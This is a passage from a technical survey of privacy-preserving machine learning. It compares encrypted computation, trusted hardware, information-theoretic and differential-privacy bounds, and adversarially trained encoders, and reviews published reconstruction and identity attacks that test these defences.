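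To add two hidden numbers, each party adds its own shares. To multiply x by y, the parties need three more hidden numbers, a, b and c, where a and b are random and c = ab. They reveal only the differences d = x − a and e = y − b, which look random, and then compute shares of

xy = c + db + ea + de

A neural network consists mostly of additions and multiplications, so the parties can compute it this way. Each multiplication uses up a fresh set of a, b and c, and producing these sets takes much of the time.

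Bittner and colleagues used this to recognise eight emotions in recordings of about 3.5 seconds. They averaged the MFCCs over each recording, so the input was a single vector of 40 numbers. The model was 70.3% accurate, the same as without encryption. The table gives the time per recording with their fastest protocols at that accuracy.

| Who computes | Machines | If all follow the rules | If one may cheat |
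|---|---|---|---|
| User and company | 32 cores each | 40.5 s | 316 s |
| User and company | Larger | 4.2 s | 32.3 s |
| Three servers | 32 cores each | 2.1 s | 12.4 s |
| Three servers | Larger | 0.26 s | 1.6 s |

The second column gives times for protocols that also detect a party who breaks the rules during the computation. With three servers, users must trust that at most one is corrupt, because any two together hold enough shares to recover the features. With two parties, users don't need to trust anyone else, but in this test the user had their own server with a very fast connection to the company's. A phone on a mobile network would take much longer.

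Bittner and colleagues conclude that private, real-time classification for voice assistants is achievable. Their results support this for short classification tasks, but not for dictation. A transcription service would need a far larger network and the features of every frame, which at ETSI's rate means about 4,500 MFCCs for 3.5 seconds of speech instead of 40.

*PrivDFS* also relies on servers that don't collude, but it divides the features themselves among them, so each server gets only part of the representation. This is more efficient than computing on random shares, but unlike a random share, a single part may still reveal some information to its server.

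#### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets one server do the work on encrypted numbers while only the user has the key. In the version that Pathak and colleagues describe, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encryption of their sum:

E[x] · E[y] = E[x + y]

Here E stands for encryption, not an encoder. Raising E[x] to the power w gives the encryption of wx, so the server can compute weighted sums of features it can't read. The user's device has to take part in other steps, such as finding the largest score.

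Computing on encrypted features used to be extremely slow. Pathak and colleagues report that speaker verification on a 2 GHz desktop computer took 3.2 seconds for each second of speech without encryption, and 12,133 seconds, or about 3 hours 22 minutes, with 1,024-bit keys. Encrypting the features accounted for 70% of the longer time. These figures are more than a decade old, and both computers and encryption schemes have improved a great deal since. In 2020, Bittner and colleagues estimated that their method, with parties who follow the rules, was still about 100 times faster than an earlier emotion detector based on homomorphic encryption. Encryption requires less communication and no group of independent servers, but the user still has to trust the company to apply the right model.

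#### Trusted hardware

Some processors can set aside a protected area, or enclave, whose memory the rest of the computer can't read. The user's device encrypts the features so that only the enclave can decrypt them, and a program inside it classifies them at close to normal speed. Bittner and colleagues mention real-time speech classification with Intel's version, SGX, and real-time keyword recognition on phone processors with ARM's TrustZone.

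Computing inside an enclave is much faster than computing on encrypted numbers, but it needs special hardware, and the features exist in readable form inside the enclave. The user has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program in the enclave. Researchers have extracted secrets from Intel's SGX enclaves several times by measuring side effects such as timing.

#### An attack on a secure protocol

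SCiFI was a cryptographic protocol for checking a face from a camera against a watch list. The two sides were supposed to learn only whether there was a match, and its designers claimed security only if both followed the protocol. In 2013, Luong, Gerbush and colleagues showed in *Reconstructing a Fragmented Face from a Cryptographic Identification Protocol* that if one side doesn't, a face can be reconstructed even though the cryptography works as designed.

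SCiFI describes a face as a list of zeros and ones. For each part of the face, such as a corner of the mouth, it marks with ones the four most similar patches in a public collection and the two preset distances closest to the part's actual distance from the centre of the face. With 30 parts, and 20 patches and 10 distances for each, the list has 900 entries, of which exactly 180 are ones. The protocol reports a match if two lists differ in fewer entries than a threshold.

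A dishonest server puts a fake face on its watch list, with a one in the first position and zeros everywhere else, and sets the threshold to 180. If the victim's list also starts with a one, the two lists differ in 179 places and the protocol reports a match; if it starts with a zero, they differ in 181 places and there is no match. The server repeats this with the one in each of the other positions, and after 900 fake faces it has the victim's whole list without breaking the encryption.

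Luong and colleagues then turned the list into a picture by pasting in the average of the four marked patches for each part. These averaged patches covered about 40% of the face. To fill in the rest, they rebuilt the whole picture from 194 eigenfaces, put the known patches back, and repeated this until the picture stopped changing. The result was a blurry sketch, with features taken from similar faces and invented skin between them. Thirty volunteers tried to pick the right person from four photographs, and their median score was 41%, compared with 25% for guessing. A program trained to compare such sketches with photographs got 50%.

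Protocols that catch cheating during the computation don't automatically prevent this, because the fake face is an unusual input and the server then follows every rule. The designers could require each side to prove that its input has the right form, but Pathak and colleagues warn that such proofs greatly increase the overhead. The same problem arises when the private input is the company's model. A company could supply one of Malekzadeh and Gündüz's leaking classifiers to a perfectly secure computation and rebuild the user's picture from the scores, unless the protocol reveals only the winning class.

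## Measuring how much a feature reveals, and the limits on hiding it

Encrypted computation and trusted hardware hide features from the server but require extra time or equipment. A less demanding approach lets the server read the features but uses an encoder that leaves out the private part. A classifier should be able to predict the task label Y from the feature vector Z, while Z should contain as little information as possible about the raw data X or a private attribute S, such as the speaker's identity.

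### The trade-off in bits

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a label with eight equally likely values has 3. The conditional entropy H(S|Z) is the uncertainty about S that remains, on average, for someone who has seen Z. Mutual information is the number of bits that Z reveals about S:

I(Z;S) = H(S) − H(S|Z)

It is zero when Z and S are independent, and equals H(S) when Z gives S away completely. The designer looks for the encoder that maximises

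I(Z;Y) − λI(Z;S)

where λ sets how much usefulness they will give up for privacy. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, write the same goal as minimising H(Y|Z) − λH(S|Z).

There is a limit that no encoder can avoid. If Z determines Y, anyone who has Z can work out Y and use it to guess S. So Z reveals at least as much about S as Y does:

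I(Z;S) ≥ I(Y;S)

Suppose Y and S are yes-or-no labels, each "yes" half the time, and they agree for 80% of people. Before seeing Z, the attacker has 1 bit of uncertainty about S. Knowing Y leaves

−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits

so at least 0.28 bits leak. An attacker who simply guesses that S equals Y is right 80% of the time.

Allowing more errors on the task hides S only gradually. If the classifier gets Y right 90% of the time, an attacker who uses its answer as a guess for S is still right at least 70% of the time. To reduce the attacker to random guessing, the designer has to accept errors on 30% of people. Zhao and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind, but it can be loose. In this example, it implies only that hiding S completely requires an error rate of at least 7%.

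An encoder can't fully hide a private attribute if the information it must reveal narrows that attribute down. In *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training*, Klein and Nabi (2025) trained an encoder to reveal which of 20 broad groups a small photograph belonged to but hide which of 100 classes it showed, with five classes in each group. A classifier named the right group 82% of the time. Picking one of the five classes in that group at random would then be right about 16% of the time, and their simulated attacker scored 16%. They list the ideal result as 100% for the group and 1% for the attacker, but this is impossible because a perfect group label already lets the attacker score 20%.

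### How closely the task and the secret are linked

When Y and S are nearly independent, I(Y;S) is close to zero and the conflict can be mild. For example, the single Fisherface number that detects glasses carries little information about who is wearing them. An encoder that sends only Y meets the limit exactly, but then the device does the whole classification. Real encoders send more than Y so that the server can do part of the work, and the avoidable leaks come from this extra information.

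Dictation is the opposite case. If the words are both the task and the secret, then Y = S and I(Y;S) = H(S), so features good enough for a perfect transcript reveal all the words. A better encoder can't prevent this, so to keep the words private, either the device has to do the transcription or the server has to compute on data it can't read. The speaker's voice is a separate secret with a much weaker link to the words, so an encoder can remove more of it without harming the transcript.

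The limit also applies to the raw data. Features that identify a handwritten digit must carry at least log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information about the image. That can be enough to reconstruct the image fairly well. Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, averaged all the training images of each digit and found the averages surprisingly close to individual images, especially for 0, 1 and 7. The average of many cat photographs doesn't look like any particular cat. Tests on digits, which are common in this field, can therefore overstate how much features would reveal about photographs.

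### What each measure guarantees

| Measure | What it guarantees | Against whom |
|---|---|---|
| Error of a tested reconstruction attack | Nothing beyond the test | Only the attacker tested |
| Accuracy of attribute inference | Nothing beyond the test, and only for that attribute | Only the classifier tested |
| Conditional entropy | A minimum average error | Anyone with no other information about the secret |
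| Fisher information | A minimum mean squared error, averaged over inputs | Anyone, if the designer has modelled the data correctly |
| Local differential privacy | A limit on telling any two inputs apart | Anyone, whatever else they know |

The results of one attack can badly understate a leak. In *LDP-Slicing*, Cao, Li and He (2026) protected face photographs by randomly flipping bits in their pixels. They trained a network to decide whether a protected picture and an ordinary photograph showed the same person, and it was right only about 54.5% of the time on the LFW photographs. Yet a face recogniser trained on protected pictures was 99.75% accurate at deciding whether two faces matched. An attacker who knows the method could protect the ordinary photograph in the same way and give both pictures to that recogniser, so the 54.5% result is very weak evidence of privacy.

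Average scores can also hide the people most at risk. *Can We Share Speech Data With Differential Privacy?* (Tsaprazlis, Varsamis and colleagues, 2026) added noise to a numerical description of each speaker's voice. At one noise level, the attacker's average performance was close to guessing, but the attacker could still confirm 20–30% of true matches while wrongly accepting only 1% of false ones.

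Some researchers estimate a privacy parameter, ε, from samples of an encoder's output. In *Picture the Epsilon*, Zareian Jahromi, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested four such methods on artificial data with known answers. Two of the methods indicated large leaks even when the output was unrelated to identity. A carefully designed test can disprove a claimed guarantee, but a test that finds no violation is inconclusive.

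### Conditional entropy and squared error

For a yes-or-no secret, a result called Fano's inequality turns conditional entropy into a minimum error rate p for any attacker:

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) ≥ H(S|Z)

With 0.72 bits of uncertainty left, p is at least 20%, which matches the example above. *How Breakable Is Privacy* (2025) applies the inequality to rebuilt images and notes that "success" can mean a good likeness rather than an exact copy.

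Nobody can calculate H(S|Z) exactly for a neural encoder, so Zhao and colleagues substitute the prediction loss of the best attacker they trained. A stronger attacker would have a lower loss, so their estimate can only overstate the remaining uncertainty, and the "guaranteed" error rate may be too high.

For reconstruction, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization*, prove that the smallest possible mean squared error ξ satisfies

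ξ ≥ (1/(2πe)) exp(2H(X|Z)/d)

where d is the number of pixels or sound samples, and H is in natural units (1 bit is about 0.69). The bound holds for any attacker, including one who knows the encoder and the distribution of the data perfectly. It is exact if the remaining uncertainty about each pixel is an independent bell curve of the same width. Each extra bit per pixel that the features reveal divides the minimum error by four.

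This minimum generally falls to zero if an encoder produces continuous numbers and adds no noise. Xia and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise and model the features as a set of clusters. Tight clusters with wide gaps between them are best, because the noise then hides the differences within a cluster without confusing one label with another. Xia and colleagues train encoders using an estimate of the entropy. The estimate is a weaker guarantee, because real features may not fit the cluster model and the entropy of natural images is unknown.

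#### When squared error and recognisability disagree

This kind of bound can be a poor measure of privacy, as speech shows. ETSI's extended features use 5,600 bits per second for 8,000 samples, or 0.7 bits per sample. By the formula, they lower the minimum squared error by a factor of at most 2^1.4, or about 2.6, compared with knowing only what speech is generally like. The features preserve nearly all the words even though they reveal little about the waveform.

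A face that is merely too bright can mislead in the same way. Conversely, Hwang and colleagues point out that an attacker can get a fairly low error on handwritten digits by drawing any white squiggle on a black background. They extend their bounds to LPIPS, which compares two images by the patterns a neural network detects in them. No attack beat these bounds, but the bounds were loose and barely changed as the encoder sent fewer numbers, so they are not yet much use for choosing an encoder.

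### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how strongly the features respond to a small change in the input, compared with the noise. For an encoder that adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, it is the matrix

F = JᵀJ/σ²

where J records how much each feature changes with each pixel. Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, take the average of its diagonal entries, which they call dFIL. If an attacker's guesses are right on average for every image, their mean squared error is at least 1/dFIL.

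Real attackers don't work like that, because they lean towards what images usually look like. For them, Maeng and colleagues prove

mean squared error ≥ 1/(average dFIL + P)

where P describes how tightly the usual structure of the data already constrains each pixel. Suppose a pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation 0.2, and the phone sends it with noise of the same size. Then dFIL and P are both 1/0.2² = 25, and the minimum error is 1/50 = 0.02. Always guessing the average would give 0.04.

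Maeng and colleagues used dFIL to set the noise in a network that classifies small colour photographs. Without noise, the network was 92.7% accurate. With 1/dFIL set to 100, a network trained to cope with the noise was 58.0% accurate when the device ran only the first layer, and 87.6% when it ran most of the network. Without that training, accuracy fell to 10.1% and 33.5% respectively.

These bounds are averages, so some photographs may be easier to rebuild than they suggest. P also has to be estimated from data, and in one test an attack beat the calculated minimum.

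Hwang and colleagues tightened the bound by treating each direction in the data separately. Suppose the combined information from the features and prior knowledge is 100 along one direction and 1 along another. The older formula averages the information first and gives a minimum error of 2/101, or about 0.02. The new one averages the errors, ½(1/100 + 1/1), and gives 0.505. The new bound is higher because an attacker can't make up for a poorly known direction by knowing another one very well.

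Hwang and colleagues' method can give a minimum reconstruction error even without noise, if the encoder discards the same directions for every input. For eigenfaces, if faces followed a multivariate normal distribution, this minimum would be the sum of the discarded eigenvalues divided by the number of pixels, which is also the one-line decoder's error. Neural encoders rarely discard a direction completely, so Hwang and colleagues count very weak directions, those below a cut-off, as discarded. When they set the cut-off too high, attacks reconstructed inputs with less error than the calculated minimum. They chose a safe cut-off by experiment, so the minimum is not fully guaranteed for neural encoders.

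### Local differential privacy

Local differential privacy requires the device to randomise its output before sending it. For every pair of inputs x and x′ and every set T of possible outputs, it demands

Pr(Z in T, given x) ≤ e^ε × Pr(Z in T, given x′)

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. If x and x′ are equally likely, an attacker can correctly guess which one the device had at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time. That is 52% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1 and 99.3% for ε = 5. At ε = 20 it is 99.9999998%, so the guarantee on its own gives almost no protection. The limit holds however much computing power or outside information the attacker has.

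The same limit applies to the honest server. On a yes-or-no task where both answers are equally common, no classifier can reach 99% accuracy unless ε is at least ln 99, or about 4.6. Hwang and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Carlini and others that an encoding can't be both useful and strongly private in this sense.

#### Why a fixed encoder earns no guarantee

If a fixed encoder without noise gives two recordings different features, and T contains only the features of the first, then the probability of landing in T is 1 for the first recording and 0 for the second. Differential privacy would require 1 ≤ e^ε × 0, which is false for every value of ε. Ordinary MFCCs, eigenface coefficients and neural embeddings therefore have no differential privacy, even if they are hard to reverse.

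#### How much noise it takes

The usual remedy is to add random noise to every feature, drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale Δ/ε. The sensitivity Δ is the largest possible sum of absolute differences between the entries of two feature vectors. *PQFed* (2025) adds this noise to principal component coefficients. *Universal Semantic Disentangled Privacy-preserving Speech Representation Learning* (2025) adds it to learned speech features, because training an encoder to fool a speaker classifier gives no guarantee for speakers outside the training set.

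The sensitivity grows with the number of features. For face embeddings with 512 entries, scaled to length 1, the absolute differences between the entries of two embeddings can add up to 2√512, or about 45. At ε = 1, every entry then needs noise with a scale of about 45, which is roughly a thousand times the size of a typical entry (about 0.04).

A company that wants only the average over a million users can tolerate the noise because most of it cancels out, but a service that has to recognise one person from one vector can't average it out. If the device sends more vectors, their ε values add up. At ε = 1 per frame, ten seconds of MFCCs have a total ε of 1,000.

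Underestimating the sensitivity can make a privacy guarantee look stronger than it is. Kaushik and colleagues found that Laplace noise hid age, sex and ethnicity in face embeddings but damaged recognition, and they reported the best protection at an ε of 0.1 or less. They set the sensitivity to 2, the largest straight-line distance between two embeddings. But adding Laplace noise separately to each entry requires a larger sensitivity, the largest possible sum of the absolute differences between corresponding entries. For embeddings with 512 entries, this raises their ε of 0.1 to about 2.3.

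Maeng and colleagues compared differential privacy with dFIL at the same minimum error for an attacker whose guesses are right on average. When the minimum mean squared error was 0.01, on pixels from 0 to 1, the network was 87.5% accurate with noise set by dFIL and 33% accurate with noise set by differential privacy. Differential privacy needs more noise because it covers the worst possible pair of inputs, while dFIL depends on how the network in use responds to real photographs.

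### Accuracy at stated guarantees in 2026

#### Faces

Cao and colleagues report high accuracy and a formal guarantee, but the guarantee covers one pixel at a time. Their program first removes the broad shapes that people use to recognise a face. It then writes each pixel as 24 bits and randomly flips some of them, flipping the bits that matter most less often. The table gives the accuracy of deciding whether two LFW photographs show the same person; guessing would score 50%. The middle columns are calculated from their formulas for images of 112 × 112 pixels.

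| ε per pixel | ε for the whole image | Top brightness bit left unchanged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,544 | 54% | 52.9% |
| 5.2 | about 65,000 | 69% | 89.3% |
| 12 | about 151,000 | 87% | 99.3% |
| 20 | about 251,000 | 96% | 99.75% |
| No protection | none | 100% | 99.77% |

At ε = 1, the recogniser is barely better than guessing. At ε = 20, it works almost perfectly, but even the guarantee for a single pixel is meaningless. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee for a whole image is loose, and argue that independent flips break up the patterns that make a face recognisable. But the recogniser's accuracy shows that patterns specific to each person survive. Their attacks failed to rebuild recognisable faces at ε = 5.2 and 20, which is encouraging, but the guarantee doesn't extend that result beyond the attacks they tested.

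#### Voices

Tsaprazlis and colleagues got a much better result for speech by protecting only the speaker's voice. Their system transcribes the recording, computes a voice embedding of 2,048 numbers, changes the embedding, and synthesises speech from the transcript in the new voice.

Adding noise to the embedding worked badly. The embedding's length was limited to 18.5, so two embeddings can be at most 37 apart. At ε = 1, the noise would have an average length of about 76,000. Changing the amount of noise affected the attacker's error rate only when ε was above about 2,600. At lower values of ε, which add more noise, the synthesiser probably stopped producing usable voices.

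The alternative method replaces the speaker's voice with one of 527 public donor voices. The program picks donor j with probability proportional to exp(εsⱼ/4), where sⱼ is the similarity between that donor and the speaker, from −1 to 1. At ε = 1, the most similar donor is at most 1.65 times as likely to be picked as the least similar one, so the choice reveals almost nothing about the speaker. Up to ε of about 100, the attacker did no better than chance, and the word error rate stayed below 8%. A designer can therefore set ε = 1 and get a meaningful privacy guarantee for the voice with few word errors.

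This works because the words hardly depend on the speaker's voice. The system passes the transcript on unchanged, so it doesn't protect what the person said. Someone who reads the transcript may also recognise the speaker from their vocabulary and phrasing.

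## Features trained to defeat a simulated attacker

Nobody can calculate exactly how much a neural encoder's features reveal, so many designers train the encoder alongside other networks that act as attackers. They adjust the encoder so that the attackers fail to extract private data while the intended classifier still works. Researchers call this adversarial training. A GAN uses the same idea to make generated speech realistic.

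### How the Privacy Adversarial Network works

Liu and colleagues designed their Privacy Adversarial Network (PAN) for phones that send features to a cloud service. It has four parts:

- The encoder E runs on the phone and turns the raw data x into features.
- The task classifier predicts the label the service needs, such as what a driver is doing.
- The attribute attacker predicts a private label, such as who the driver is.
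- The reconstructor tries to rebuild x.

The last three receive only E(x). For the two classifiers, the error is the cross-entropy, which is low when a network gives the right answer a high probability. For the reconstructor, it is the squared difference between x and the rebuilt version. If L_task, L_attr and L_rec are the three errors, training adjusts the encoder to minimise

λ₁L_task − λ₂L_rec − λ₃L_attr

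Because of the minus signs, the encoder's loss falls as the attackers' errors grow, and the three weights set how much each goal counts. If the private attribute is unlabelled, the designer can set λ₃ to zero and train against the reconstruction attacker alone.

The attackers have to keep learning too, because an encoder can easily defeat an untrained opponent. For each batch of training examples, the program does the following:

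1. Adjust the encoder and the task classifier to reduce L_task.
2. Adjust only the attribute attacker, to reduce L_attr.
3. Adjust only the reconstructor, to reduce L_rec.
4. After three rounds of these steps, adjust the encoder and the task classifier once to reduce the combined loss.

The designer finds the weights by trial and error. With λ₃ fixed at 0.2, the best λ₁ was 0.6 for recognising what drivers were doing, but 0.2 for recognising people's activities from motion sensors. After training, the phone needs only the encoder. On a Xiaomi Mi6, encoding an input took 26 to 102 milliseconds across five tasks, and the encoder took up at most 310 kilobytes.

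### The driver test

In their main case study, Liu and colleagues imagined an app that recognises what a driver is doing from a photograph taken in the car, and a user who wants to hide who is driving. The full dataset contains 22,424 photographs of 26 drivers, and the case study used 80 test photographs of ten of the drivers.

| What the app receives | Behaviour recognised | Driver identified | Reconstruction error (log scale) |
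|---|---|---|---|
| Raw photographs | 98.2% | 93.6% | 0 |
| Features from an ordinary network | 96.1% | 65.6% | 0.035 |
| Features from PAN | 99.1% | 23.1% | 0.163 |

PAN made drivers much harder to identify, but the attacker's 23.1% accuracy is still well above chance. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time if the attacker knew which ten drivers were in the sample, and 3.8% of the time if the attacker had to choose among all 26.

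A real app would also send many photographs from each trip, and an attacker could combine the guesses. If the wrong guesses were independent and spread evenly over the other nine drivers, the right driver would usually be the most frequent guess after about 50 photographs. In practice, the attacker would probably make the same mistakes on similar photographs, so combining guesses would help less.

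The test also provides little evidence that PAN would protect new users. To identify a driver, the attacker needs labelled photographs of that person, so the ten drivers were presumably among those PAN had trained on. An encoder that has learned to make 26 particular people hard to tell apart may not hide the identity of someone new.

Liu and colleagues show pictures of a bus rebuilt from features of an encoder trained to recognise buses. The bus was still visible, but the road behind it was not. This helps if the private information is in the background, but not if it is the object itself.

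### Did privacy improve accuracy?

PAN's features gave better accuracy on the driving task than the raw photographs or ordinary features. Liu and colleagues call this surprising and conclude that privacy and utility don't always conflict.

They have a reasonable explanation. Discarding information may help a network trained on a limited number of examples, because it may have learned to rely on accidental patterns. It wouldn't help a perfect classifier, which would already ignore whatever it didn't need. A network trained to tell buses from sailboats, for example, may learn that buses come with roads and sailboats with water, and then misclassify a sailboat on a trailer. Training an encoder to prevent reconstruction may make it drop the background, since the background makes up much of a picture.

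The driver test is very weak evidence for this, though. With 80 photographs, each one counts for 1.25 percentage points, so PAN's lead of 0.9 points over raw photographs is less than one photograph, and its lead of 3.0 points over ordinary features is between two and three. None of the percentages in the table corresponds to a whole number of photographs out of 80 (79 correct would be 98.75%), so they may be averages over several runs or come from a larger set.

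The choice of weights can change accuracy by far more than 0.9 points. On the driving task, PAN's accuracy ranged from 87.3% to 99.8% across settings, so picking the best one after seeing the results could easily produce a small apparent gain.

Later work mostly found a drawback. In 2022, Yang, Li and colleagues, in *Measuring Data Reconstruction Defenses in Collaborative Inference Systems*, trained encoders against a reconstructor, following PAN's objective, on small colour photographs in ten classes. The table shows the results when the device ran only the first block of the network. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the original photographs with those rebuilt by an ordinary decoder, and was 0.942 without any defence.

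| Weight on defeating the reconstructor | Task accuracy | SSIM of rebuilt photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.1% | 0.945 |
| 2 | 79.8% | 0.457 |
| 5 | 76.5% | 0.309 |

The defence had no effect at the lowest weight. Reducing the similarity to 0.309 lowered accuracy by another 6.6 percentage points. Training against an attacker may sometimes improve accuracy, particularly where backgrounds are misleading, but a designer shouldn't rely on this.

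### Requiring a minimum reconstruction error

*AutoGAN-based Dimension Reduction for Privacy Preservation* (Nguyen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2019) sets a target for how badly the attacker must do. Its method, AutoGAN-DRP, is meant for a company that uses face recognition to control access to its computers. A local device reduces each photograph to as few as three to seven numbers, and a server uses those numbers to decide whether the person has permission.

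They define privacy by the condition

E[dist(x, x̂)] ≥ ε

where x is the photograph, x̂ is the attacker's reconstruction and dist is the squared error. The E here is an average over photographs, and this ε is unrelated to the one in differential privacy. A larger ε means a worse reconstruction and, by this definition, more privacy.

Like PAN, AutoGAN-DRP trains an encoder with a classifier and a reconstructor. It adds a discriminator, which compares the rebuilt faces with random images scattered around the average training face. Training pushes the encoder to make the rebuilt faces resemble these images, so the attacker's reconstructions move towards the average face.

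The average face also limits how large ε can be. An attacker can always ignore the features and return that face, so no encoder can force a sensible attacker to do worse than that. The largest values Nguyen and colleagues reached were 0.035, 0.052 and 0.067 on three sets of faces. If these are errors per pixel, as their sizes suggest, a typical pixel was wrong by 19%, 23% and 26% of the range from black to white.

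The paper's training condition reverses the inequality, requiring an average error of at most ε, so the penalty would apply to reconstructions that are too poor. This may only be a misprint, but it makes the method harder to reproduce.

#### Faces that people could not recognise

For their main tests, Nguyen and colleagues randomly divided the people in each dataset into those with permission and those without, so guessing would be right about half the time. For comparison, they also reduced the photographs by principal component analysis (PCA), the method behind eigenfaces, and reversed the reduction with a pseudo-inverse.

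| Dataset | Photographs | People | Best accuracy from seven numbers | Accuracy when rebuilt faces were unrecognisable | PCA accuracy, faces still recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 400 | 40 | 93% | 79% | 75% |
| Extended Yale B | 2,470 | 38 | 90% | 80% | 71% |
| CelebA (part) | 1,709 | 80 | 80% | 73% | 68% |

AutoGAN-DRP did better than PCA on both counts, which is unsurprising because its encoder trains directly on the permissions, while PCA keeps whatever varies most, whether or not it relates to them. However, hiding the faces lowered accuracy by 7 to 14 percentage points, and few companies would accept a system that makes the wrong decision about one person in five.

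The comparison also gave PCA a harder test than AutoGAN-DRP. PCA's decoder is the best linear one possible and needs no training beyond the PCA itself, whereas the attack on AutoGAN-DRP used a neural network trained only on the training photographs, about 300 for AT&T. A real attacker could run the encoder on many thousands of public faces and train a much better decoder. The judgement that people couldn't recognise the faces was also the researchers' own, since they report no test with other viewers.

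#### Why pixel error misses identity

A larger problem is that nobody tried to identify the people from the seven numbers. Because the groups were random, the only way to predict someone's permission from their face is to use information about who they are. Features that put most people in the right group must therefore carry some information about identity.

Identifying one person out of 40 takes only log₂ 40, or about 5.3, bits. A perfect answer about whether someone has permission reveals only one of those bits, but a vector of seven unrounded numbers can hold far more, and nothing in AutoGAN-DRP's training penalises the encoder for separating individuals. The encoder could give each person their own cluster of vectors while making every reconstruction look like the average face.

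*FaceLinkGen* (2026) shows that hiding a photograph's pixels doesn't necessarily hide the person's identity. It attacked three face recognition systems that protect photographs by altering their frequency components. The attack matched protected faces to the right person more than 98.5% of the time, and generated new faces with the right identity more than 96% of the time. It didn't need to recover the original pixels, so guaranteeing a minimum pixel error in any reconstruction would not have stopped it.

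AutoGAN-DRP looks more promising for recognising facial expressions, which have little to do with identity. Using one to seven numbers per face, it recognised expressions with 77% to 91% accuracy, at a reconstruction error of 0.037 to 0.039. GAP, an older method that alters the photograph itself, reached 72% at the same error. The two errors aren't quite comparable, because GAP's measures how far the altered picture is from the original, and an attacker might be able to undo some of the changes.

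### A stronger attacker trained later

Privacy requires that the best possible attacker fail against the finished encoder, but adversarial training only pits the encoder against a few networks of fixed design that are still learning. The encoder can lower the combined loss either by discarding private information or by rearranging it so that these particular networks can't recover it.

PAN's attribute loss even rewards an encoder for making the attacker confidently wrong. Suppose the private attribute is sex, and the encoder makes the attacker classify every woman as a man and every man as a woman. This maximizes the attacker's error, but anyone who reverses the answers, or trains a new classifier on the finished encoder's output, is right every time.

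#### Cleaning the features first

Yang and colleagues built an attack specifically for features with a defence. The attacker can run the victim's encoder but doesn't know its parameters. The attack has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network, with no defence, to do the same task on the attacker's own photographs.
2. Run those photographs through both encoders, to get pairs of protected features z and clean features z_c.
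3. Train a network M to turn the protected features into clean ones, by minimising ‖M(z) − z_c‖².
4. Train a decoder D together with M to rebuild the photograph, by minimising ‖D(M(z)) − x‖².

One experiment applied this method to a large network that predicts the sex of celebrities, using an encoder trained against a reconstructor at the highest weight. The table gives the structural similarity (SSIM) of the reconstructed faces.

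| Where the device stops | No defence | Defended, ordinary decoder | Defended, features cleaned first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second block | 0.785 | 0.370 | 0.618 |
| Third block | 0.698 | 0.331 | 0.452 |
| Fourth block | 0.625 | 0.369 | 0.417 |
| Pooling layer | 0.551 | 0.405 | 0.420 |
| First fully connected layer | 0.452 | 0.399 | 0.397 |

At the second block, the new attack recovered more than half of the similarity that the defence had removed, and the mean squared error fell from 0.124 to 0.032. The cleaning network's only information about the victim's photograph came from the protected features. It added general knowledge of faces and a better way of decoding those features, so they must still have contained much of the detail that the defence was meant to hide.

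At the same layer, the attack also raised SSIM from 0.289 to 0.500 against noise and from 0.416 to 0.591 against setting random features to zero. The attacker didn't need to know the design of the victim's network, but the attacker's own network had to produce features of the same size. In a test on small colour photographs, three different designs for the attacker's network all raised SSIM from 0.457 to between 0.67 and 0.68.

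In the deepest layers, cleaning made almost no difference. This supports the advice of He and colleagues to run at least one fully connected layer on the device. But the attack used a plain decoder, so the result doesn't show that those layers are safe. Lei and colleagues' diffusion attack, which recovered far more from deep layers than older attacks did, might do better here.

These results show that a poor reconstruction by one decoder is weak evidence of privacy, even when the encoder was trained against a decoder of the same general kind. PAN's driver features may not fail in the same way, because Yang and colleagues trained their own encoders, without an attribute attacker.

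#### Ten protected-photo methods

Some services and apps share an altered photograph instead of features, so that software can still estimate age or expression but not identify the person. In *GAN-Invert*, Kashyap and Ali (2026) attacked ten such methods. Some shuffle pixels, some add artificial make-up, and others replace the person's identity in a generated image. Two of the ten can be reversed with a password.

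The attacker knows the method but not the victim's key or settings. They apply the method to public photographs with their own keys, then train a network to reconstruct the originals from the altered pictures. Training penalises wrong pixels, faces that give different results from the originals in a recogniser or an attribute classifier, and faces that a discriminator can identify as generated. Training took 5.2 hours per method on one graphics processor, which would cost about $12 at the rental price the researchers quote for a faster processor.

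Kashyap and Ali set every method to the same average accuracy, about 89%, on age, sex, race and emotion. They then searched for each face among 1,000 people, using different photographs of the same individuals.

| Recogniser | Altered photographs | Rebuilt, average of ten methods | Rebuilt, most resistant method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 19.5% | 87.1% | 74.9% |
| CosFace | 21.2% | 88.8% | 78.4% |

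The attack used ArcFace in training, so the ArcFace score alone could reflect quirks of that recogniser. This is unlikely, because CosFace, which was not used in training, gave much the same result. Searching among 5,000 people instead of 1,000 lowered the accuracy by about 13%. Even the altered photographs were far from anonymous, since the recognisers identified them much more often than the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 people.

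The rebuilt pictures also looked like the original faces, rather than only matching their features. Their SSIM ranged from 0.75 to 0.89 on the main dataset. When Kashyap and Ali made the changes strong enough to hide identity, accuracy on the useful tasks dropped by 40%.

They also offer a theorem that a network can reverse any method that makes only limited changes, with arbitrarily small error, but this can't be right in general. Rounding every pixel to the nearest multiple of ten changes it by at most five, but 41 and 43 both become 40, and no network can determine the original value from the result. The experiments are much stronger evidence than the theorem.

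The *GAN-Invert* results may not carry over to features. An altered photograph usually keeps the eyes, nose and mouth roughly where they were, and the attacking network passes edges and textures straight from input to output, which it can't do with a vector of seven numbers. *GAN-Invert* therefore doesn't break PAN or AutoGAN-DRP, but it does show defences that looked effective until someone trained an attacker on their outputs.

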